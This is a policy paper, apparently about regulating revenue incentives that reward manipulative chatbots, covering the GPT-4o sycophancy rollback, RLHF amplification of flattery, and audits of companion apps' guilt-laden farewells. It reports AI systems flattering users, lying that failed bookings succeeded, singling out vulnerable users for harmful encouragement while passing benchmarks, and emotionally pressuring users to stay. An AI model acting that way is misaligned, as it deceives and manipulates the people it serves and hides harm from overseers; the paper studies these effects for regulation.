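# Regulating the economic incentives behind manipulative and controlling AI products

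## How revenue can reward manipulation, and where the law can act

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language, using a model trained on very large amounts of text. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, handle many tasks, and some people also turn to them for emotional support. Companion chatbots, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, offer a continuing relationship like one with a friend or partner. The two types overlap in practice. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Goutbeek (2026) counts ChatGPT as a companion whenever someone uses it as one. He cites a survey in which up to 19% of high-school students reported that they or a friend had used AI as a romantic partner, and 42% as a friend.

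Every reply uses a little computing power, and companies cover the cost through subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. Each of these revenue sources rewards a slightly different kind of product, and some of what they reward works against users' interests. Lawmakers can ban particular manipulative practices or try to change which practices are profitable.

### Terms

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement rather than by giving reasons or accurate information. A chatbot manipulates a user if it responds to her saying she may cancel by telling her it will be all alone without her. A reply listing the features she would lose is also meant to keep her, but it gives her information to weigh.

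Controlling design narrows a user's practical freedom to leave, refuse or choose otherwise. A companion app can do this without any clever text, for example by accepting a subscription in one tap but a cancellation only by email. A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as an upgrade screen with a bright button for the paid plan and faint grey text for keeping the free one. European texts often prefer the term "deceptive design", which is used in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026), a position paper from the digital-rights network EDRi.

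Engagement is measured use: time spent, messages sent, days returned. Engagement optimisation means changing a product, or training a model, so that those numbers rise. A company does this when it tries replies that end in a question against replies that don't, and keeps whichever version draws more messages. The numbers can be large. Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation. (He calls this nearly eight times the average ChatGPT session, though a day's total and a single session are not quite the same measure.)

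Lock-in is the difficulty of switching to another product, and with chatbots much of that difficulty can be emotional. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with a newer one, users who had bonded with the old model protested, and the company brought it back within days.

High engagement does not prove manipulation, because people also return to good products. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) argues that big platforms do not manipulate consumers by offering a service they value highly, even though it keeps them there, but that deliberate attempts to lock them in may be manipulative.

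### From revenue to harm

Money reaches the conversation through several steps:

source of revenue → business metric → training signal → design feature → conduct towards the user → harm

When advertising funds a chatbot, advertisers pay for views, so managers track how many messages users send. Engineers then need a signal to train the model on, and they commonly get it from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and training adjusts the model towards the kind they liked. People like compliments and agreement, as Goutbeek points out, so the model drifts towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The company may also give the chatbot a human name, a warm voice and a memory of what users have confided. The result may be a reply that praises a user's plan to stop taking her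 medicine, and she is harmed if she acts on it.

Nobody has to intend the harm, and the sequence need not run to its end. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. It is fairly good for the step from design to attachment. In a randomised controlled trial with 3,532 participants, which Goutbeek cites, relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent use wanted the AI more afterwards, but their well-being did not measurably improve. For the step from revenue to design, Goutbeek relies on an analogy with social media, where Meta drew 99% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising and the industry steadily refined features such as infinite scroll. In clinical trials, however, therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders compared with patients on waiting lists. Similar technology can help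 or harm, which is a reason to look at the earlier steps in the sequence.

### An invented example: subscription and advertising

These made-up figures show how the source of revenue changes the reward for the same design. A user sends 500 messages a month, each message costs the company 1 cent, and she stays for 10 months on average. The company makes the bot clingier, and she sends 600 a month. One version of the business charges her a flat $20 a month, while the other is free and earns 3 cents of advertising per message.

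| Design | Messages a month | Length of stay | Profit with subscription | Profit with advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bot | 500 | 10 months | $150 | $100 |
| Clingier bot | 600 | 10 months | $140 | $120 |
| Clingier bot, longer stay | 600 | 12.5 months | $175 | $150 |

With a flat subscription, extra messages add costs but no revenue. Clinginess lowers the monthly margin from $15 to $14, which loses the company $10 over the user's stay. With advertising, each message earns 2 cents after costs, so the same clinginess makes the company $20.

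The last row shows that a paid product is not necessarily safe. A subscription removes the company's reward for making users chat more, but still rewards it for keeping them subscribed. If the bot also makes the user stay longer, subscription profit rises to $175. At $14 a month, the company is back at its original $150 after about 10.7 months, so keeping the user three extra weeks is enough to break even.

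A company that annoys its users loses less revenue if it relies on advertising. At $12 a month, the advertising business matches its original $100 after 8.3 months, so the clingier bot could drive users away more than six weeks early and still break even. Real companies also cap usage, change prices and sell extras, any of which would change these figures.

### Why competition may not remove the reward

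Competition might not drive out a clingy bot, even if users dislike it and a rival offers a calmer one. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999) explains why. Psychologists had shown that people's errors of judgement are systematic and therefore predictable, so whoever controls how a choice is presented (the wording, the order of the options, the display) can influence it. A seller who makes a product look safer or more useful than it is can charge more or sell more. Sellers who don't do this fall behind, and the market moves towards a state in which only firms that exploit these errors survive. Hanson and Kysar called this practice "market manipulation" and defined it as using cognitive biases to influence people's perceptions and, through them, their behaviour.

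Milton Friedman had defended the assumption that economic actors are rational by comparing them with an expert billiards player, who plays as if he knew the physics without needing to know it. Hanson and Kysar turned this reasoning against their opponents, arguing that surviving firms will likewise behave as if they had studied consumer psychology. The argument fits engagement optimisation uncomfortably well, since a company that keeps whichever version draws more messages never has to learn why it works.

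The argument assumes that biases last, that the seller controls the setting, and that exploitation is more profitable than honesty for long enough to matter. Hanson and Kysar called manipulation an "inevitable" result of competition, which is too strong because they had shown an incentive without measuring it. They described the examples in their article as anecdotal. In one, the maker of Campbell's Soup knew that shelving the cans out of alphabetical order raised sales by six per cent.

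Fifteen years later the law professor Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argued that digital technology makes the incentive larger. A shop assistant can read one customer's mood but cannot redesign the shop to suit her, while a mass advertiser reaches millions of people with much the same pitch. Online firms can tailor their approach to each customer and do so on a mass scale, which Calo calls "the systemization of the personal". In his example, a florist's website raises its price because it has data showing that the buyer has just quarrelled with her spouse. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) summarises online sellers' added powers as the ability to record what users do, design the interaction and contact customers unprompted.

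Calo's argument assumes that firms can detect individual weaknesses, and he admitted that this was partly speculation in 2014. He also conceded that firms have strong reasons to "help and delight" their customers, and he thinks the law should intervene only where the interests of firm and consumer clearly diverge. Chatbots make his assumption about detecting weaknesses easier to accept. Goutbeek cites research in which empathetic replies made users more willing to share personal information.

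*Phishing for Phools* (Akerlof and Shiller, 2015) uses the idea of equilibrium to explain "phishing", by which it means getting people to do things that serve the phisherman and not the target. It compares markets to supermarket checkout queues, which are nearly equal in length because each arriving shopper picks the shortest (quoted at length in Naked Capitalism's *Angling for Dollars*, 2015). Opportunities for profit disappear in the same way. If a human weakness offers unusual profit, Akerlof told the IMF (2015), some investor looking for a place to put money will find it. One company's restraint therefore changes little, because another company will exploit the same weakness.

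This requires free entry, and it requires that we can tell people's weaknesses apart from their wants. The economist Tabarrok disputed that distinction in *A Phool and His Money*. He said he enjoys the unplanned purchases that Akerlof and Shiller treat as a supermarket's trap, and asked how anyone is to decide which wants are genuine. His question is fair for chatbots too, since some users like being flattered and know they are being flattered. Kling, in *Phools and Their Money*, objected that Akerlof and Shiller's book gives no criterion for predicting which markets will exploit their customers and which will serve them.

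*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) comes close to supplying one. In its model, a platform offers a user one product at a time from a list. Each product has a quality θ, which is 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The user cannot see θ, but she holds a belief μ, the probability she assigns to the product being good, and learns by using it. Bad news about a bad product arrives at a rate γ. But some bad products are "glossy", and no bad news arrives while the gloss lasts. The gloss fades at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average.

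The platform charges μ, the most she will pay, so each moment of use has a net value of θ − μ to her. If her beliefs are right on average, she breaks even. As long as no bad news comes, μ rises, and so does the price.

Now the platform learns, from data on similar users, which products start out glossy, and the user does not realise that it knows. If it offers her a glossy product, her belief in the product will rise for a while, but the product is bad and she will eventually find out. When ρ is large, this eventual bad news outweighs the temporary gain, so the platform steers her towards better products and both sides benefit from the data. When ρ is small, the platform does better by offering the glossy product, even in some cases where she initially thought less of it than of the alternative. The platform's profit rises, while she pays a rising price, μ, for a product whose quality, θ,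 is zero. A longer list of products then makes her worse off if the list is already long enough and her initial beliefs barely distinguish the products, because a longer list is more likely to contain a glossy one.

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, manipulation is more profitable the longer a product can seem better than it is. They had online shops, games and social media in mind, but the idea also applies to chatbots. A programmer who runs faulty code discovers the problem within a minute, while a man whose chatbot assured him that his estranged brother is entirely to blame may not discover the error for years. If the model is a guide, flattery is most profitable in personal and emotional conversations.

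The model's weak point is its assumption that the user draws no inferences from what the platform offers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if she did, there would be an equilibrium in which she treats any offer other than her own favourite as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not use its extra information. The model also contains only one platform, so it cannot show that competition fails to reduce manipulation. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, the Brookings Institution's summary of the work, says it is unclear whether several competing platforms would manipulate less, and that the answer may depend on how far consumers recognise that they could be manipulated.

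### The reply from reputation and switching

Defenders of markets think that consumers recognise a good deal. A Mises Institute review of *Phishing for Phools* lists several restraints on firms: the brands and goodwill they can lose, rivals who advertise better terms, customer reviews and rating services. The law professor Epstein (2006) went further in *Behavioral Economics*, arguing that generic mistakes about what things are worth cannot survive in voluntary, unregulated markets. Kling made the milder claim that in many markets, competition, cultural norms and regulatory institutions together ensure that mostly decent firms survive. Because he includes regulation among these safeguards, his claim gives little reason to oppose it.

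For this discipline to work, a user has to notice the harm, trace it to the product, have a better alternative and be able to put up with the difficulty of switching. A company can also use its good name to sell bad products, a practice that Akerlof and Shiller call "reputation mining", according to Advisor Perspectives' *Can the Free Market Protect Consumers* (2015). Akerlof's main example, in the IMF interview, is the credit-rating agencies, which had built a reputation for accuracy over almost a century. When finance became more competitive, an agency that gave a low rating lost the client, and the agencies came to systematically overrate mortgage securities. Competition caused this harm because the clients who could switch agencies were not the investors who relied on the ratings. An advertising-funded chatbot is similar, in that advertisers pay for it but users rely on it.

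Even when users can switch products, an honest rival may fail to win them. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* studies firms that sell a basic product cheaply and recover the money on expensive add-ons that short-sighted customers overlook. A companion app, for example, might offer free chat and sell costly virtual gifts. A rival with fair prices could warn users about the gifts, but a user who heeds the warning will stay with the first app, because free chat without the gifts is a better deal than the rival can offer. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and in their model hidden costs flourish even in highly competitive markets. The effect depends on add-ons that a wary customer can easily do without.

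The return of GPT-4o shows that pressure from users can have ambiguous effects. When customers complained, the company immediately restored the model they had grown attached to, much as defenders of markets would predict. Such pressure corrects the faults that users notice, but an agreeable chatbot may not seem faulty to the person it is harming. Competition probably restrains crude tricks that irritate people, but there is much less reason to expect it to restrain pleasant ones.

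### Where each legal instrument acts

Much existing law covers individual consumer decisions, such as a purchase prompted by a misleading screen. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) criticize European rules of this kind for addressing particular choices rather than "the structural conditions that generate them". The available legal instruments apply at different points in the process by which revenue can reward manipulation.

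A tax acts on the source of revenue. In the invented example, a 10% tax on advertising revenue would cut the gain from extra messages from $20 to $17 per user, so clinginess would still be profitable. The effect of a ban depends on which link the legislature targets. Goutbeek would target revenue by restricting advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. A ban on guilt-inducing farewells would target conduct, but the company could switch to a tactic that the text does not mention. Calo suggested requiring firms to offer a paid version with stronger privacy. That would weaken the reward for extra messages, but a subscription can still reward the company for keeping users subscribed longer.

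A design duty requires a company to guard against known risks when it builds its product, so it covers the training signal and the design feature. A duty of loyalty would require the company to put the user's interests before its own when the two conflict, and could also cover the business metric. The law on estate agents, which Calo discusses, is a modest precedent. An agent who helps a house buyer usually earns more when the buyer pays more, so some jurisdictions impose a duty of fair dealing towards the buyer. The hard part is deciding when interests conflict, and Calo observed that people disagree even about something as ordinary as a more relevant advertisement.

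Disclosure informs users when the conduct occurs, for instance by telling them that a recommendation is sponsored. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, fully alert users can prevent the platform from manipulating them, which suggests that disclosure could achieve a lot. According to the Brookings summary, however, such information is unlikely to change behaviour significantly, and Hanson and Kysar expected sellers to keep shaping perceptions around any warning the law required.

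Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. A company that expects to pay will count that cost in advance, so liability also affects its decisions before any harm occurs. In the example, expected damages of more than $20 per user would outweigh what the advertising business gains from extra messages. Hanson and Kysar (2000) defended enterprise liability, under which a maker is liable for injuries its products cause whether or not it was at fault. Its advantage is that courts do not have to work out which bias the company exploited.

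In an audit, an independent examiner inspects the model, the training process or the company's internal metrics. By itself, an audit changes the company's financial incentives only if customers react to the published results, as Goutbeek hopes they would to a scheme modelled on Euro NCAP, the European safety ratings for new cars. Audits may be more useful as a source of evidence for the other instruments, because most of the conduct at issue takes place in private conversations that regulators don't see.

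## Training on user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but began withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users excessively. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts of the episode, that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

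### How the update passed its tests

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies by combining several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets.

The April update combined several changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem only on too much attention to short-term feedback.

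The new version did well on offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. However, some of the expert testers who chatted with it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' unease.

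Complaints began right away. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to block launches over problems with personality or honesty even when A/B results look good, and to announce even subtle updates.

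*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a sharper disagreement. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and one called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy had not been explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing.

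The rollback also did less than it seemed to, because OpenAI restored a March version, known as GG, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose.

### What OpenAI was counting

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023, and that some colleagues did not understand why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

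The company defends this measure. In OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, it says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for, and that people return because the product is useful. But a return rate cannot distinguish a satisfied user from a dependent one. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (Unhappy people may simply use it more.)

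OpenAI wanted subscribers, and it needed growth to justify its valuation to investors. Advertisers did not create this incentive, because ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time. The clearest evidence of the pressure to grow dates from after the April update. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the same date.

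A Wall Street Journal report, reposted in Low's (2025) *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a second source of approval data. Millions of times a day, OpenAI showed ChatGPT users two replies and asked which they preferred. Training on these choices had helped make GPT-4o successful, and one person who worked on the model called the resulting rise in daily users a "wow" bump. Engineers kept relying on such data for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. In December 2025 Altman, worried about competition from Google, asked staff for "better use of user signals". He believed the company had by then dealt with the worst effects.

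### The users who wanted it back

OpenAI briefly removed GPT-4o in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman told reporters that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model.

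When OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Making a product less agreeable can anger its users. They protested that GPT-5 was colder, and by October 2025 OpenAI was offering a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one.

### Why approval can teach flattery

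Training can produce flattery even if the people who rate replies don't want it, as long as they rate agreeable replies a little higher on average. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic in which models of human preferences often favoured convincingly written sycophantic answers over accurate ones.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training enlarges such a bias. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and before reinforcement learning the model agrees with it in a share p of its replies. Let d be the extra reward that an agreeing reply earns over a correcting one, and let β measure how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. In the simplest case, where d is the same for every pair of replies, the share of agreeing replies after training is

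p′ = p·e^(βd) / (p·e^(βd) + 1 − p)

A model that agreed 30% of the time before this training will agree 54% of the time afterwards if βd is 1, and 76% if βd is 2. Only the product matters, so a slight bias in the ratings with hard training can raise agreement as much as a strong bias with gentle training. When rewards vary from reply to reply, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

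A model that almost never agrees with a particular falsehood is fairly safe, because a βd of 1 raises agreement only from 1% to 2.7%. Models are likely to agree with a user's mistake less often in arithmetic than on whether she should leave her husband, so approval data probably does the most damage to personal advice.

### Experiments with simulated audiences

Training on approval can also produce worse behavior than flattery. Five months before the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, received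 ratings, and trained on the conversations rated especially high or low. The four settings were therapy-style chats, a booking assistant whose tool fails, advice about trying something harmful, and political questions.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had gone through, because users could not see the error and rated good news highly. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward the model for endorsing a harmful wish. The model learned to identify these users from hints about their character and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

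The attempted remedies did not work reliably. Adding safety examples improved benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from lying to talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues invented the vulnerable users in their experiment, and they concede that one of their settings is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them. The models were also small by today's standards, although the effect appeared in a model more than three times as large.

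In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over an audience rather than help users. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote competing versions of each message, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them, and training reinforced the majority's choice. The table gives results for a method in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the untrained model's.

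| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false or misleading claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row. In the row above it, Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised deceptive marketing by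 5.7%.

Human participants preferred the trained model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims persuaded people. The simulated customers also never learned that a pitch had misled them, so the experiment leaves out the loss of reputation that defenders of markets rely on.

### Experiments with people

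Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Humans did so in response to 39% of general requests for advice. The paper reports that the models did so "49% more often" across its comparisons, which appears to mean percentage points. The Decoder puts individual models 38 to 55 points above the human rate on these requests, which implies that a typical model endorsed the user well over 80% of the time. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of online disputes in which the human verdict had gone against the user.

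The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or challenged their conduct. After eight rounds, those with the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

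In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, replies influenced people's judgements equally whether their tone was warm or neutral. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its influence either. If the finding about tone holds generally, OpenAI could not have solved the problem just by making GPT-5 less effusive.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Their evidence for the "dependence" in their title is what people said they would do after one conversation. OpenAI's A/B test provides some evidence of actual behavior, because users of HH did return more often. But HH differed from other versions in several ways, so flattery may not have been the reason.

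### Did OpenAI want a flattering model?

Together, the April update and the experiments make a strong case that training on approval signals can make a model flatter users without anyone intending it. They do not show that OpenAI sought flattery for profit, though some coverage suggests it did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the Times investigation as reporting that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction. The investigation itself supports the narrower claim that OpenAI chose which version to release partly by users' return rates. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew HH within days even though test users had kept coming back to it.

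A more plausible charge is that OpenAI was careless about a known risk. Staff had warned about overusing approval data, and after April 2025 the company had seen what could happen. This matters to the families now suing OpenAI, who accuse it of putting engagement before safety. It also matters to regulators because, as Goutbeek points out, intent is hard to prove when a behaviour emerges from training instead of being programmed.

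### What law could require of training

Approval data also makes models more useful, and any rule on training has to allow for that. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI says, and the ratings come from the product's users. How much they improve a model is less clear. According to the Journal report reposted by Low, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Flattery may explain some of that popularity, and so may clarity or tact, which science tests don't measure.

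A ban on approval data would therefore lose something valuable, and it may not be necessary. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. The model otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. A regulator could require that training not increase sycophancy and let the company choose the method. Someone would still have to decide which of a user's beliefs are false, which is harder when the belief is about a family quarrel than when it is about the capital of a country.

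Lawmakers could instead forbid companies to use engagement as a training objective. By OpenAI's account, the April update would probably have complied with such a rule. The new reward signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company considered how often users returned later, when it chose among finished versions. Choosing the version that brings the most users back also optimises for engagement, so an effective rule would have to cover release decisions as well as training.

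Regulators could also require companies to disclose what they optimise for. OpenAI disclosed some of this voluntarily in its second account of the update, which the software developer Willison (2025) welcomed after criticising the first as "relatively thin". But a list of reward signals would not have been enough to predict the flattery in April, because each change had looked harmless and the problem came from their combined weight. Companies will resist publishing the exact weight given to each signal, because competitors could copy it. Disclosure also might not make flattery less profitable, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the chatbot that flattered them.

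A duty to keep test records looks more useful. The records would cover A/B results, testers' comments and the reasons for each release, and could settle whether OpenAI's testers flagged sycophancy before the launch. Good records would also make it easier to hold a company liable, which raises the expected cost of ignoring a warning. Outsiders cannot easily recreate this evidence. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, general benchmarks missed the harm, and finding it required conversations like those used in training, which only the developer has.

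However, a company that must keep every warning has a reason to ask for fewer. A duty to keep records would work better alongside a duty to test. For example, Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits before release.

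## Companion apps that hold users back when they say goodbye

Anyone can chat with a companion app for a few minutes and see how it responds to a goodbye, even though outsiders cannot see how the company trains its chatbot. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, did this 1,200 times and found that popular companion apps often reply with guilt, a teasing hint or a refusal to let the user go. They then measured whether such replies keep people chatting and whether they put people off the product, both of which a company would need to know to decide whether the tactic is profitable.

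### What the apps sell and what they measure

When the researchers tested them in 2025, Replika, Character.AI and Chai all sold premium features, and Chai also carried advertising. Character.AI added advertising in the middle of that year and in-app purchases early in 2026 because it needed the money. Computing alone cost the company $10 million a month in 2025, while subscriptions brought in at most $2.8 million a month and revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million. Koebler (2026) reported on the company's court filings in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises the figures.

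Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 despite heavy use. In its filings, the company cited legal costs as one cause, after families sued over teenagers' deaths, but described the business as unsustainable even without those costs. It had tried to save itself through advertising, which turns long conversations from an expense into income and so raised what the company stood to gain from each extra message.

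Companion apps lose many of their users over time, which makes users' attachment valuable to the companies. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described something like mourning a partner, according to Goutbeek, and the company reversed the decision.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), Chai described how it pursued engagement and wrote that the critical property of a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. Chai most wanted to raise retention, the share of users still chatting a given number of days after their first conversation, usually measured at day thirty. Because that takes a month to measure, it also tracked the average number of messages a user sends per session.

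The researchers started with a language model trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. They then trained a second, smaller model to score how engaging its replies were. Paying people to label replies would have been slow, so they inferred the labels from users' behaviour. Under one rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, only the last reply in a conversation counts as unengaging. Other rules used star ratings or the button that asks for a different reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. In live tests with groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

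When a chatbot answers "good night" with "sleep well", the user usually sends no further message, so a scoring model trained under the K = 1 rule learns to rate "sleep well" as a poor reply. "Wait, one more thing" would score better. This could happen without anyone at Chai intending it, and Irvine and colleagues report nothing about farewells. Two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that produced any, so either the method does not reliably produce them or Chai had changed it.

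### How the apps answered

Some users say goodbye to chatbots before they leave. In a preliminary study, De Freitas and colleagues searched conversations from three services for about 60 farewell phrases and found them in 23% of conversations on one service and about 12% on the other two. The share passed 50% in the longest conversations, so users who say goodbye tend to be the most engaged.

The main audit covered six widely used apps, with 200 goodbyes for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". Only the apps' replies were real, although the abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells". Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand and agreed almost every time.

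Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for these five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium add-ons, which fits the idea that revenue shapes design. However, advertising does not explain the differences among the other five, because the two apps with the highest rates and the one with the lowest all carried ads.

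### What the replies did to people

In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which the researchers built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a neutral answer or one of five manipulative answers from the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared, but participants could stay for up to ten more minutes. The table combines the results with those of a later experiment, in which 1,137 other people read a single exchange from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

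| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
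| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

(A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye altogether, made up 3% of manipulative replies, and the experiments left it out. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement comes from the reply that hinted at something left unsaid, which drew 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 for the neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the increase is about three messages and 82 seconds.

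Statistical tests suggested that the hint worked by making people curious, and that anger was one reason people sent more messages after each of the five replies. Angry participants wrote back but did not linger. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations. In three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was polite about it, even when the chatbot had role-played grabbing their arm. This undermines the assumption behind Chai's method that people who go on chatting find the replies captivating.

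Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well after both, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

The setting was artificial, since the participants were paid adults who said goodbye because they were instructed to, and none of them saw the same trick twice. A lonely user who has talked to one companion for a year might feel the guilt that these participants did not.

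### Does the tactic pay?

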